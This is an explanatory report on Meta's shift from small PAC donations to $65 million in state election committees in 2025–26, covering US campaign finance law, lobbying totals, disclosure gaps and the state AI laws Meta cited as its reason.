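# Meta's move from small political donations to record election spending on AI

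## How can a US company spend on elections, and how did Meta do it before 2025?

Meta Platforms is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and one of the large developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Until 2025 it spent heavily on lobbying but very little on elections. In August and September 2025 it put $65 million into political committees for races in the US states, citing state laws on AI. It began spending the money in Texas and Illinois in February 2026, and took back $25 million that July and August.

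The size of the change depends on which spending is counted. Company money can legally reach American politics by half a dozen routes, each with its own payer, limits and paperwork. Spending by one route is often a poor guide to spending by another, so this section explains the rules before describing Meta's record.

### What the law allows

Federal law bars corporations from giving their own money to candidates for Congress or the presidency. A company can, however, set up and run a corporate PAC (political action committee), which collects voluntary donations from individuals connected to the company and passes them on to candidates. The company can pay the PAC's overheads, but must keep its own money separate from the donations. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers these rules, therefore calls a corporate PAC a separate segregated fund.

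A company may ask only its "restricted class" to contribute to its PAC, a group that includes executives, stockholders and their families, according to the FEC. Each person may give the PAC up to $5,000 a year, according to *Forming a Corporate Political Action Committee*, a guide by the law firm Venable. An established PAC may give a federal candidate up to $5,000 per election, according to the FEC's *Corporate PAC Operations, Part 2* (2025). The primary and the general election count separately, so a candidate can get at most $10,000 from one PAC in an ordinary campaign. An individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in 2025–26, according to the FEC's *Understanding ways to support federal candidates*. The PAC files reports with the FEC on the money it raises and gives, and the FEC publishes them.

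State elections follow state law. Texas, like the federal government, bars corporate gifts to candidates, while California allows them up to a limit. Where a state allows such gifts, the company pays from its own treasury, and the gifts are disclosed in that state's records. Each state has its own format, so a company's state giving is much more tedious to add up than its PAC's.

None of these limits applies to independent expenditures, meaning spending for or against a candidate that the spender does not coordinate with any campaign. A company cannot contribute to a candidate for Congress, but it can spend $100 million on independent advertisements praising that candidate. Companies have been allowed to do this since 21 January 2010, when the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. FEC*. According to the FEC's summary of the case, the Court overruled an earlier decision that had allowed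 governments to prohibit independent expenditures by corporations, but left the ban on corporate contributions in place.

The difference between the two rules comes from how the Court reads the constitutional guarantee of free speech. Paying for a political advertisement counts as speech, so the government needs a strong reason to restrict it. The Court accepts preventing corruption as a reason, and takes corruption to mean the exchange of money for official favours. A gift to a candidate carries that danger because the candidate receives something useful and can promise something in return. In the Court's view, an advertisement that an outsider plans alone does not, because there is no agreement to exchange anything and the candidate may not even find the advertisement helpful. This reasoning no longer applies if the company consults the campaign about the advertisement. The Code of Federal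 Regulations accordingly lets corporations make independent expenditures but prohibits coordinated ones.

Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, thought this notion of corruption too narrow. Candidates can learn from the news who spent heavily for them, or who might spend against them next time. The legal requirement of independence bars spenders from planning with candidates, but it doesn't prevent candidates from feeling grateful to them or afraid of them.

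A second ruling, by a federal appeals court in March 2010, created the super PAC. The court held that if independent spending cannot corrupt a candidate, neither can a donation to a group that only spends independently. USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition* describes the resulting committees, which may take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions as long as they spend only on independent expenditures. Super PACs may not give to candidates. They must identify themselves and report their spending, because eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* voted to keep the rules that require this of political advertisers. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a Montana law and applied *Citizens United* to the states, and companies have since been free to spend without limit on state legislative races too.

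A "Section 527 organisation" is a group that exists to influence elections and is covered by Section 527 of the US tax code. PACs and super PACs all qualify, so the term gives little indication of what a group may do. Companies can fund such groups from their treasuries. A group that works only on state races reports its donors and spending to state election authorities or to the tax authority, under rules that vary, so its money is harder to trace than a federal super PAC's. Meta calls its own committees Section 527 organisations, while the press mostly calls them super PACs.

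Inaugural committees, which pay for the festivities when a president takes office, are exempt from contribution limits because the election is over, so US companies may give them any amount. Committees must report donations of $200 or more within 90 days, according to *Major corporate interests and megadonors gave $239 million to fund Trump's inauguration*, an NBC News report copied by NBC News Clone. An amended 327-page filing by the Trump Vance Inaugural Committee (2025) lists $246.8 million in donations accepted and $6.2 million refunded.

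Companies can also lobby, which means paying people to persuade lawmakers and officials, whether or not an election is under way. They can spend without limit on their own staff and outside firms, and quarterly federal reports show the amount and the subjects. The reports name the bills a company lobbied on but don't have to show which side it took, according to *Meta Platforms, Inc*, a contributions.fyi page that compiles federal records.

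### Meta's PAC

Facebook, now Meta, formed its PAC in 2011, and the PAC has always been small. The figures below come from ProPublica's *Facebook Inc. Pac* and, for the years after the name change, *Meta Platforms, Inc. Pac*, which reproduce the committee's reports to the FEC. The 2023–24 figures are the sum of the monthly and other periodic reports, because the headline total covers only 2024. The total for 2021–22 covers only 2022.

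| Period | Received | Paid out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | $547,071 | $484,754 | ProPublica |
| 2015–16 | $639,367 | $675,628 | ProPublica |
| 2017–18 | $700,044 | $721,756 | ProPublica |
| 2019–20 | $564,146 | $566,895 | ProPublica |
| 2022 only | $185,493 | $149,012 | ProPublica |
| 2023–24 | about $341,600 | about $333,500 | ProPublica |

The PAC's spending peaked in 2017–18 and had fallen by more than half by 2023–24. MapLight (2020), a group that tracked money in politics, noticed the decline early. Its count, which is lower than the totals above, fell from $519,000 in the 2016 campaign to $459,000 in 2018 and $239,000 in the 2020 campaign up to September 2020. MapLight took this as a sign that the company was focusing more on hiring Washington insiders to fight regulation. That may be right, but the PAC's income, which depends on voluntary contributions from employees,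 fell too.

The PAC's donations are very small by the standards of American campaigns. A contribution report for December 2025, hosted by NOTUS, lists cheques mostly between $500 and $3,000. According to contributions.fyi, the PAC gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, and the largest recipient, the California Democrat Pete Aguilar, got $15,000.

The PAC has given to both parties. In May 2016, when conservatives were accusing Facebook of bias, Sessa-Hawkins (2016) found in *Facebook's PAC has given more money to GOP candidates* that Republicans running for federal office had received more from the PAC than Democrats had. Five of its 23 largest recipients in the 2020 campaign were Republicans, including the top recipient, Representative Steve Scalise, who got the $10,000 maximum while arguing that Facebook's algorithm held back conservative posts. Of the 2021–2026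 money, 52% went to Republicans and 46% to Democrats, but these figures leave out anyone who has since left Congress, so they are a rough guide to what the PAC intended at the time.

MapLight found that, as of September 2020, the PAC had not given to any challengers in that campaign. Small donations to sitting members of both parties can do little to change who wins, but they can keep a company on good terms with whoever holds office, which is a different purpose from a super PAC's.

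The PAC's one public stand on principle did not last. On 11 January 2021, five days after the attack on the Capitol, Facebook suspended its political contributions. When the PAC resumed giving that May, it said it would exclude members of Congress who had voted against certifying the 2020 election, according to an internal announcement reported in BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Resuming Political Contributions*. Scalise, Mike Johnson, Jim Jordan and Ted Cruz all cast such votes, but Citation Needed's list of Meta's gifts for 2025 and 2026 shows between $2,500 and $4,500 for each of them.

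### Gifts from the company itself

Meta's own money went mainly to state politics. The company publishes a record of its corporate contributions to state candidates and Section 527 organisations since 2013, and each contribution is roughly the size of the PAC's. *Meta Platforms Inc*, from the campaign-filings aggregator SomaliScan, lists $5,500 in October 2024 to Mike McGuire's campaign for California insurance commissioner and $5,900 in June 2025 to Lisa Calderon, a candidate for the state assembly.

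Meta gave more to groups of state politicians. Contributions.fyi records $225,000 from Meta to DLGA, the Democratic Lieutenant Governors Association's committee, and classes it as a gift to a super PAC. SomaliScan lists $100,000 from Meta to the same committee in October 2024. Popular Information reported a large contribution in 2021 to the Republican State Leadership Committee, which backs Republicans in state races, and noted that it seemed to conflict with the pause Facebook had announced that January. Meta had therefore used routes without contribution limits before 2025, but only for six-figure sums at most, given to organisations that other people ran.

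Meta rarely made seven-figure gifts. In 2016 it gave more than $1 million each to the host committees of the Democratic and Republican national conventions, the local bodies that help pay for those events. *Meta donates $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund* (2024), a Bloomberg report published by Fortune, found that over the next eight years the company made only modest donations to a small number of state-level committees and candidates.

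Meta's next seven-figure gift was $1 million to President-elect Donald Trump's inaugural fund, which a company spokesperson confirmed in December 2024. The money came from the company, though some accounts credit it to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive. By contrast, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave $1 million of his own money, and Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025) lists him separately from the corporate donors, including Meta.

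The gift was new for Meta, which had given nothing to Joe Biden's inauguration or to Trump's first. In the bachelor's thesis *Why Do Companies Change Their Political Activity in the Age of Trump?*, Jörnland (2025) checked the FEC's records for 2017 and found donations from Microsoft and Amazon but none from Facebook. The gift was only about 0.4% of the fund. Other large technology companies gave the same amount, so it probably bought Meta little that its rivals did not also get.

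Accounts of Meta's political money often include two other payments from 2025 that were not election spending, since neither went to a campaign or paid for an advertisement about a candidate. In January Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle a lawsuit that Trump had brought over the suspension of his accounts after the Capitol attack. Miller and Madhani (2025), in *Meta will pay $25 million to settle Trump lawsuit*, reported from people familiar with the terms that $22 million would go to the non-profit behind his future presidential library and the rest to legal fees and other litigants. The settlement is unrelated to the $25 million that Meta later withdrew from its committees, or to the lawsuits over children and privacy. In October the White House named Meta among the donors to the president's new ballroom, without saying how much each had given. Both payments may well have improved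 Meta's relations with the administration.

### Executives' own money

Meta's employees have given far more than its PAC has. Bloomberg, drawing on the research group OpenSecrets, reported that employees had donated $4.7 million for the 2024 elections as of that December, with 80% going to Democrats. That is about 14 times what the PAC paid out over the same two years. Because donors have to state their employer, compilations often list these gifts under the company's name, which can make it look as if Meta itself backed Democrats four to one.

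Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's chief operating officer until 2022, donated more than any other employee in the 2020 campaign. MapLight counted 116 donations from her totaling more than $319,000, all to Democrats, including the legal maximum to each of 42 candidates. Joel Kaplan, the Republican who heads Meta's global affairs and a former treasurer of its PAC, gave to many Republican senators and candidates, according to Citation Needed's list for 2025 and 2026. The same list includes $10,000 from Brian Rice, a vice-president for public policy and also a former PAC treasurer, to the Democrats' committee for House races.

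Zuckerberg has given little to candidates in recent years. Sessa-Hawkins found in 2016 that he had donated to both parties, but more to Democrats. MapLight mentions a committee with ties to him that spent almost $1 million supporting Senator Jeanne Shaheen in 2014. In September 2024, Fortune (2024) described him as notably absent from the list of individual donors, because for four years he had given through the company's PAC. The law caps donations to the PAC at $5,000 a year, the amount he gave in January 2026.

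Zuckerberg's best-known political money came from him and his wife, Priscilla Chan, not from Meta. In 2020 the couple donated more than $400 million to non-profits that made grants to election offices, so that people could vote during the pandemic. The grants paid for running the election and did not go to any candidate. Trump called the effort a plot against him, his supporters named it "Zuck bucks", and 28 states went on to ban private funding of election administration. In April 2022 Zuckerberg's spokesman said he would make no more such grants. Meta's own political giving was modest in the years after, but it had been modest before 2020 as well, so the backlash may not explain the company's restraint.

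### What Meta's policy promises

Meta publishes its rules on a page about political engagement. The head of global policy oversees all corporate political activity, and a committee of independent directors oversees the policy on contributions. When choosing federal candidates, the PAC considers their general agreement with Meta's views and business interests, the company's presence in their state or district, whether they could work on issues relevant to Meta, political balance, and the interests of employees and shareholders. Meta says that executives' personal preferences play no part and that it does not make campaign contributions expecting something in return.

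That last promise is slightly at odds with the criterion of business interests. The two are consistent if "something back" means a specific favour. The Supreme Court draws the same line, allowing a company to help people who already agree with it but not to buy their agreement. Outsiders have no good way to tell from a list of payments which of the two happened.

In an earlier version of the page, Meta said it planned to support state candidates through two newly formed Section 527 organisations; the current version lists four. The clause on directors' oversight has not changed. It mentions the PAC and direct gifts to state and local campaigns but not the new groups, which have received far more money than either. The wording is loose enough to cover the groups, and the directors may well have reviewed them, but the policy does not explicitly commit Meta to such a review.

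### Was Meta cautious?

Meta's election giving before 2025 was small, but its spending on lobbying was not. The company spent about $8.7 million on federal lobbying in 2016 and $16.7 million in 2019, according to MapLight. Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) reports $19.3 million for 2023 and $24.2 million for 2024, more than Amazon or Google in both years. The advocacy group Free Press has a slightly higher figure for 2024, $24.4 million. In 2025 the total reached $26.29 million.

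Meta's spending on lobbying and through its PAC thus moved in opposite directions. Between 2016 and 2024, its annual lobbying spending nearly tripled, while its PAC's spending per election cycle halved. In 2024 Meta spent about $140 on federal lobbying for every dollar its PAC paid out. The number of its lobbyists rose from 31 in 2016 to 65 in 2024, according to Jörnland, and reached 86 by the first quarter of 2026. Meta sought political influence mainly by lobbying whoever won.

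Meta kept lobbying at roughly its old pace while its committees bought advertisements. Munis (2026) reported in *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* that Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, about $900,000 less than a year earlier but still the most of any technology company in the comparison. Issue One reported in *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) that Meta spent nearly $6 million in the second quarter, again the most among the large firms it compared. Together, the two quarters came to about half of Meta's 2025 total.

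Meta's PAC spent about $2.9 million over the eleven years from 2013 to 2024 for which figures are included, which leave out 2021. The $65 million Meta committed in two months of 2025 was about 22 times that total. The missing year would hardly change the comparison, since the PAC had stopped giving for part of it.

The ratio is striking but somewhat unfair, because the PAC's money came from employees under strict caps, while the $65 million came from the company, which faced no cap. To raise that much in a year through the PAC, Meta would have needed 13,000 people to give the legal maximum. A fairer comparison is with the company's earlier gifts from its own treasury. The two convention gifts and the inaugural one total a little over $3 million, and several years of modest state gifts would add to that. The 2025 commitment is still something like twenty times as large.

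The comparison is also between money Meta had put into its committees and money already paid out. The committees had not spent the $65 million when Meta announced the sums, and some of it went back to the company. The figure also looks much less extraordinary next to Meta's lobbying budget, at about two and a half times the 2025 amount. Every total here leaves out some of Meta's earlier political money. For 2025, the company lists well over a hundred chambers of commerce, trade associations and policy groups that it belonged to or worked with, many of which do their own lobbying, but it doesn't give amounts.

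## What did Meta set up, and what does the $65 million count?

The $65 million consists of two payments by Meta: $20 million to META California, a committee for races in its home state, and $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, an umbrella committee for the other states. Meta also set up two smaller committees, Forge the Future Project to back Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow to back Democrats. News reports often mention a fifth committee, California Leads, which Meta shares with Google. The $65 million does not include the $5 million Meta gave to that committee.

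### From the first payment to the first advertisement

Meta announced Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California) in late August 2025. The committee was to back Californian candidates who support AI and oppose strict regulation, according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*. Meta may have transferred the money slightly before the announcement. Route Fifty's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), a reprint of an analysis by the news site CalMatters, dates the transfer to July, although the date usually given is August.

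The American Technology Excellence Project followed on 23 September. Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025) called it a "nonfederal" PAC, meaning it works on state races rather than races for Congress. A Meta spokesperson, Rachel Holland, listed its aims as defending American technology companies, promoting progress in AI, and putting parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. She put Meta's investment, the larger of the two sums, at "tens of millions". She could not yet say which states the committee would start with, and said Meta had not decided how many people it would employ.

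The two party committees appeared in the records of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, that November. The first reporting period in ProPublica's *Making Our Tomorrow* begins on 18 November 2025, and the first in ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project* begins two days later. Both committees gave the IRS the same statement of purpose, to "support or oppose the election of state and local candidates", which doesn't mention a party or AI. Neither committee had received or spent any money by the end of the year.

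In December, Meta and Google each gave $5 million to California Leads, a committee founded to spend on legislative races. The venture capital firm SV Angel also donated. The committee still had more than $9.5 million in cash at the end of 2025, according to Route Fifty, so it had barely begun that spending.

None of Meta's four committees had advertised by the start of February 2026. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026), dated 2 February, attributed the full $65 million to the two large committees. Forge the Future Project bought its first digital ads later that month for three Texas Republicans, according to a Houston Chronicle story excerpted in The Weaker Party's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026).

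Meta had decided to spend the $65 million, and moved the money, about five months before that month's coverage, which could easily give the impression that the decision was new. Events in early 2026 may explain when and where the advertisements ran, but not why Meta set the money aside. Some later accounts call the $65 million a pledge, which is slightly misleading because Meta had actually paid the money, and the committees refunded part of it in July and August 2026.

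### Who runs the committees

Meta hired Brian Baker, a longtime Republican operative, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, to run the American Technology Excellence Project. Quartz reported that Zuckerberg had hired Baker before the 2024 election to build ties with Republicans.

Meta kept closer ties to META California. TechBriefly (2025) named Brian Rice, Meta's vice-president for public policy, as its head. Rice also gave the public statement when Meta launched the umbrella committee, so the same executive spoke for both parts of the $65 million. The IRS records list Khaki Brownlow as treasurer of Forge the Future Project and Nhi Pham as treasurer of Making Our Tomorrow. A treasurer keeps a committee's books and files its reports, but may have no say in which candidates it supports.

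California Leads has its own management. Simple News Channel's *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* (2026) reports that political operatives were to run it, including Nathan Click, a longtime adviser to California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom. Meta provides half of the group's funding or slightly less, and does not list it among its own organisations.

Meta probably has practical reasons for keeping separate Republican and Democratic committees, though a single committee could legally support candidates of both parties. Many state legislative districts are safe seats, where the dominant party's primary matters most, and Meta started with Republican primaries in Texas and Democratic ones in Illinois. Republican primary voters may well distrust a candidate whose advertisements come from a group that also supports Democrats, and an opponent would be quick to tell them about it. With two committees,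 the group named at the end of a Republican's advertisement has supported only Republicans. Political consultants also tend to work for one party, and a committee that hires them can draw on what they know about that party's voters.

Leading the Future, the network backed by OpenAI's president and investors, uses the same structure in congressional races. In the first three months of 2026, it sent $5 million each to American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). It also sent $3 million to a state committee in Florida. Meta's arrangement is therefore fairly ordinary for the industry, except that all the money comes from one company.

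Meta's stated policy was to favour incumbents and candidates for open seats, where no incumbent is running. This is cautious because, although it may waste money on incumbents who would have won anyway, it avoids antagonising legislators who could keep their seats and vote on bills affecting Meta for years. Meta's corporate PAC had long followed a similar rule with far smaller sums. The policy makes the committees' record of wins harder to interpret, because incumbents usually win.

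### The path of a dollar

By the usual account, Meta supports a Republican candidate in Texas by sending money from its corporate treasury to the American Technology Excellence Project, an umbrella committee. That committee passes the money to Forge the Future Project, which pays a consulting firm to buy advertisements. The candidate never receives the money.

Waltens, senior editor of the news site Texas Scorecard, found in Texas filings that the committee had spent more than $1.2 million on Republican candidates before the March primary. Nearly all of the money went through FP1 Strategies, a Virginia political consulting firm, and paid for digital advertising, mail and phone calls to voters. The largest share, about $495,000, supported Kelly Hancock, who was running for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer.

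The Hancock advertisement that opened the campaign praised his efforts to keep taxes low and did not mention AI or data centers. This was typical of the industry's advertising. By August 2026, the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, had collected more than 175 advertisements from AI-funded committees, and its researchers found that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

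The Texas Tribune (2026) connected the silence with polls in which most voters were sceptical of AI and did not want data centers in their communities. A committee trying to get its candidate elected has good reason to talk about what voters already like, and taxes are a safe topic in a Republican primary. Money that Meta gave because of AI laws can therefore pay for messages about other issues.

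The money supporting Democrats went to races in Illinois. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous online tracker compiled from public filings, lists five batches of spending by Making Our Tomorrow between 5 and 16 March. Each batch was between $47,000 and $66,000 and was divided among four races. The money paid for digital advertisements, mailers and direct contact with voters.

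In spring 2026, when people described Meta as spending $65 million on elections, nearly all of the money was still in the committees' accounts. The two party committees, Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow, each took in $2.75 million in the first quarter. Forge the Future Project spent $1.36 million of this and Making Our Tomorrow spent $694,332, for a total of about $2.05 million, or 3% of the $65 million.

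### Which payments belong in the total

The $65 million is the sum of two payments, one of $45 million and one of $20 million. Jenkins was still using that figure in August 2026. Anastasakos (2026) also used it, in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, although by then refunds of $22 million and $3 million had reduced Meta's net contribution to $40 million. The table below lists the two payments alongside Meta's other known gifts for state elections in California and the money that reached the party committees.

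| Recipient | When | Amount received | In the $65 million? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| META California | July or August 2025 | $20 million | Yes | Route Fifty |
| American Technology Excellence Project | September 2025 | $45 million | Yes | Anastasakos |
| California Democratic Party | August 2025 | $150,000 | No | Route Fifty |
| 20 California legislators | August 2025 | up to $5,900 each | No | Route Fifty |
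| California Leads | December 2025 | $5 million from Meta | No | Route Fifty |
| Forge the Future Project | January–March 2026 | $2.75 million | Unclear | ProPublica |
| Making Our Tomorrow | January–March 2026 | $2.75 million | Unclear | ProPublica |

CalMatters counted more than $25 million in contributions from Meta to 44 committees in California in 2025, nearly all of it to META California and California Leads. Adding the $45 million for other states gives a little over $70 million, a better estimate than $65 million of what Meta gave for state elections that year. This total still leaves out any gifts Meta made directly to candidates and party groups in other states.

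Meta's other political spending in California does not belong in either total. The company spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying state officials in 2025, its most in any year since it began lobbying there in 2010. It also made 34 payments worth a total of $1,245,000 to non-profits at the request of Californian officials, including Newsom. California calls these "behested payments" and requires officials to disclose them. They do not pay for campaigns, though they may earn a company goodwill.

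It is unclear whether the $65 million includes the party committees' $5.5 million. It does if that money came out of the umbrella committee's $45 million. If Meta paid the party committees directly, the $5.5 million is extra, and Meta had put about $70.5 million into its four committees by the end of March.

The evidence is mixed. The Houston Chronicle described Forge the Future Project as backed by the $45 million, and journalists continued to give $65 million as the total for all four committees, which fits the first possibility. But Waltens found that Forge the Future Project had reported receiving $1.365 million in February from Meta itself, with no mention of the umbrella committee. The anonymous tracker also records a gift of about that size from Meta on 23 February. The committee may have named Meta as the original source of money that came through the umbrella committee, or Meta may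 have found it easier to pay directly. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* describes "more than $65 million" distributed among at least four committees, which could fit either possibility. The difference is less than a tenth of the total, so Meta's commitment is about the same size either way, but it remains unclear whether the money really passed through the umbrella committee first.

The tracker can't settle the matter. In June 2026 it labelled both large committees "dormant" and put Meta's independent expenditures at $1.9 million, but its data come from the FEC, Texas and Illinois, so a committee could be active in California or Ohio without appearing there. Its transfer figures may also be unreliable. For the first quarter it lists $89,000 from Leading the Future to each of its two party committees, where Axios reported $5 million.

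Other sums are easy to count twice. Forge the Future Project reports to both Texas and the IRS, so the $1.365 million it received in February is almost certainly part of the $2.75 million it reported to the IRS for the quarter. The committee's total spending that quarter was $1.36 million, which is easy to confuse with the February receipts. The Tech Oversight Project estimates that more than $20 million of AI money had been spent on state races by August 2026, mostly by Meta and Google. Most or all of Meta's share came from money it had already given to committees, so adding it to those gifts would count that money twice.

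Short news summaries have also misattributed the totals. AllSides's summary can be read as saying that all $65 million was for candidates in California, when $45 million was for other states. The Houston Chronicle's wording could lead readers to think that $45 million went to supporting three Republican candidates, when the committee supporting them received $2.75 million that quarter.

Neither Jenkins nor Anastasakos mentions any later gifts that would raise the $65 million. The IRS figures for the party committees end on 31 March 2026, so further payments to them could have gone unnoticed, especially if they were small or came from the umbrella committee.

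### What a voter could find out

Someone who wanted to know who was paying for these advertisements could learn quite different things depending on the state.

Texas filings list the Republican committee as "Forge the Future Project with Meta" and name Meta as its "controlling entity". They also show how much the committee had received, which firm it had paid, and how much it had spent on each candidate, down to just under $9,000 for one member of the state House. They don't show what Meta wanted from the candidates, and Waltens noted that the company had not publicly set out its legislative priorities in Texas.

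California requires a committee with a corporate sponsor to carry the sponsor's name, which is why the official title is Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California. Without the parenthesis, a voter might not notice that the initials spell Meta. CalMatters used the state's public records to add up Meta's gifts across dozens of committees.

The IRS lists the same Republican committee simply as "Forge the Future Project". Readers who find the entry can see Meta listed as a "related organization", but the committee's name alone doesn't show the connection. The names Making Our Tomorrow and American Technology Excellence Project don't show it either.

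The IRS exempts political groups from tax and in return requires them to report their contributions and spending. Groups need not itemize donors who gave less than $200 in a year or payments of less than $500, but this makes no practical difference when one company supplies millions. Groups that work only on state and local races are exempt from these reports if they already file public ones with a state. Both of Meta's party committees have filed with the IRS anyway.

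The more serious weakness is timing. In an election year a group may choose to report to the IRS quarterly, and Meta's party committees did. The reports available to voters before the March primaries in Texas and Illinois covered 2025 and showed no money coming in or going out. The next reports covered the period up to 31 March, after both primaries. State filings were much quicker. In Illinois, the tracker's dated entries show Making Our Tomorrow's spending appearing every few days in the weeks before the vote.

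Meta updates its list of corporate contributions twice a year, which is useful for checking the totals afterwards but too slow for a voter in a primary. The list also covers only what Meta gives. To learn how a committee spent the money, a voter has to read the committee's own filings and know which of its names to look under.

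## Why did Meta say state AI laws required election spending?

Meta's representatives gave their reasons in September 2025, when the company launched a political committee called the American Technology Excellence Project. Brian Rice, Meta's vice-president for public policy, said a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" threatened innovation and investment in AI. He meant that each state was writing its own rules, so a company operating nationally would have to follow many different sets. Meta's spokesperson, Rachel Holland, also argued that states had introduced 1,100 technology proposals that year and that badly drafted ones could hurt the United States in its AI race with China, Axios reported. In a statement published by Quartz, Brian Baker, who helps run the committee, called for legislators who would not cede the country's technological future to "global adversaries".

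Differing state laws are a real problem for AI developers. A developer trains a large model once and offers it across the country, and building a separate version for each state would be impractical. Laws with the same aim may also define AI differently. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a review for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, lists unclear definitions as a persistent difficulty. The rest of the industry makes much the same case as Meta. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), companies argue that 50 sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage.

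However, electing friendly legislators in a few states would not make state laws uniform. If Illinois relaxed its rules and California did not, their laws would differ more than before. Only a federal law, or states copying one another, would make the rules the same everywhere. Spending on state elections makes more sense as a way to get lighter laws, and Rice said that Meta wanted to elect candidates who "embrace AI development".

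### What the 1,100 bills were

It isn't certain what Meta was counting. Axios described the 1,100 as technology policy proposals, while CIO Dive, citing a statement from Meta, reported more than 1,100 AI-related bills. Neither outlet gives a source for the number. The closest published count comes from MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients. Its *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) reports that 1,136 AI-related bills were introduced that year, of which 136 had become law by late November.

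MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly. Its count includes bills to set up study committees, fund AI education, or regulate facial recognition or self-driving cars. It also includes "right to compute" bills, which protect the use of computing from government restrictions, and bills for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. Technology companies tend to welcome both, so Meta would probably have liked some of the 1,136 bills to pass. New York's legislators often introduce the same bill in both chambers, and MultiState counts each copy.

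Most of the bills that passed put no duties on companies that build AI or use it in their business:

| What the 2025 laws do | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) | 65 | MultiState |
| Put duties only on public bodies | 19 | MultiState |
| Impose no duties at all | 26 | MultiState |
| Put duties on private developers or users of AI | 26 | MultiState |

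The 26 laws in the last row are about 2% of the bills introduced. Fifteen of them are narrow rules for businesses using AI in a particular field, such as health insurance or food delivery, and only four put broad duties on developers.

The 26 probably understate Meta's exposure, because Meta also hosts the posts of billions of people on its social networks, and some of the deepfake laws apply to websites that host deepfakes. Texas, for example, requires websites to take down sexual deepfakes within 72 hours of a reasonable request, a rule that would hardly affect most AI developers.

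Other counts suggest that a few hundred bills could have affected companies like Meta. Gluck and colleagues found 210 bills, in 42 states, that could directly or indirectly affect private companies' AI. By October 2025, governors had signed eleven of the bills that would affect companies directly, and nine more were awaiting a decision. In a supplement to their review, Gluck and colleagues sorted 1,033 bills tracked by the National Conference of State Legislatures and found that about 30% would put duties on industry. The largest group of bills in the University of Florida Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026), with 223 bills, covers governments' own use of AI.

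Even 200 or 300 bills are a lot for a company to follow, especially because legislators can change a harmless bill into a costly one late in the process. But the number introduced is a poor measure of the danger, because few bills become law. According to MultiState, states enacted about 16% of their AI bills in 2024 and about 12% in 2025, although the number enacted rose from 99 to 136.

### Four laws and what they ask of Meta

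When Meta launched its umbrella committee, Texas and Illinois had already enacted the laws described below. California's two bills were awaiting the governor's signature, and he signed both within a few weeks.

California's SB 53 is the most prominent of the four. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they apply national and international standards and industry best practice to their frontier models. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using the models internally. Meta's revenue is well above the threshold, but public information is less clear about which of its models exceed the computing threshold. Complying would mostly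 mean documenting and reporting safety work. Meta had published a framework for frontier AI in February 2025, before the law required one, so it already had a document to build on.

California's SB 243 probably affects Meta's products more directly. It covers companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can serve as a friend or confidant, and Meta offers such AI characters on its apps. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is not one. Operators also need a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. For minors, they must provide a reminder every three hours to take a break and take measures against sexual content. MultiState notes exemptions for customer service bots, video game characters and voice-controlled assistants, so the law may not cover all of Meta's AI products. The notices are easy to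 add, but it is considerably harder to identify which users are children and to reliably steer a chatbot away from certain subjects.

Illinois' HB 1806 restricts AI in psychotherapy. Licensed therapists may use it for support tasks but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients in their place, and nobody may offer AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional. Meta is not a therapy provider, so most of the law doesn't concern it. But according to Gluck and colleagues, the ban on offering AI therapy to the public may require developers to add safeguards that stop people using general-purpose models for therapy. For Meta, that could mean blocking chatbot characters that present themselves as therapists. Ordinary conversations in which a distressed user asks for advice would be harder to deal with.

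Texas' HB 149, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, applies to Meta because people in Texas use its AI, but it requires little of the company. The law prohibits using AI to encourage self-harm or crime, to infringe constitutional rights or to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal effects on different groups do not violate the discrimination rule without other evidence of intent. MultiState found that legislators had removed many of the original bill's duties on private companies or applied them only to public bodies. IAPP's *US state AI legislation* reports that the law also creates a regulatory sandbox, the second in the country after Utah's. Meta would need to check its products against the prohibited uses and keep records in case the state's attorney general asked questions.

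None of these laws looks expensive for a company of Meta's size. Lucas Hansen, founder of the non-profit CivAI, told CIO Dive he was a little surprised by how hard AI companies were fighting state rules that weren't stringent. He thought they were preparing for later battles, when the public would ask for much more. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, saw Meta's decision to start a super PAC as a sign that state laws were becoming a real threat. The two views are compatible if Meta was mainly worried about future laws. California's legislature had passed a stronger safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

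### Do the differences between states matter?

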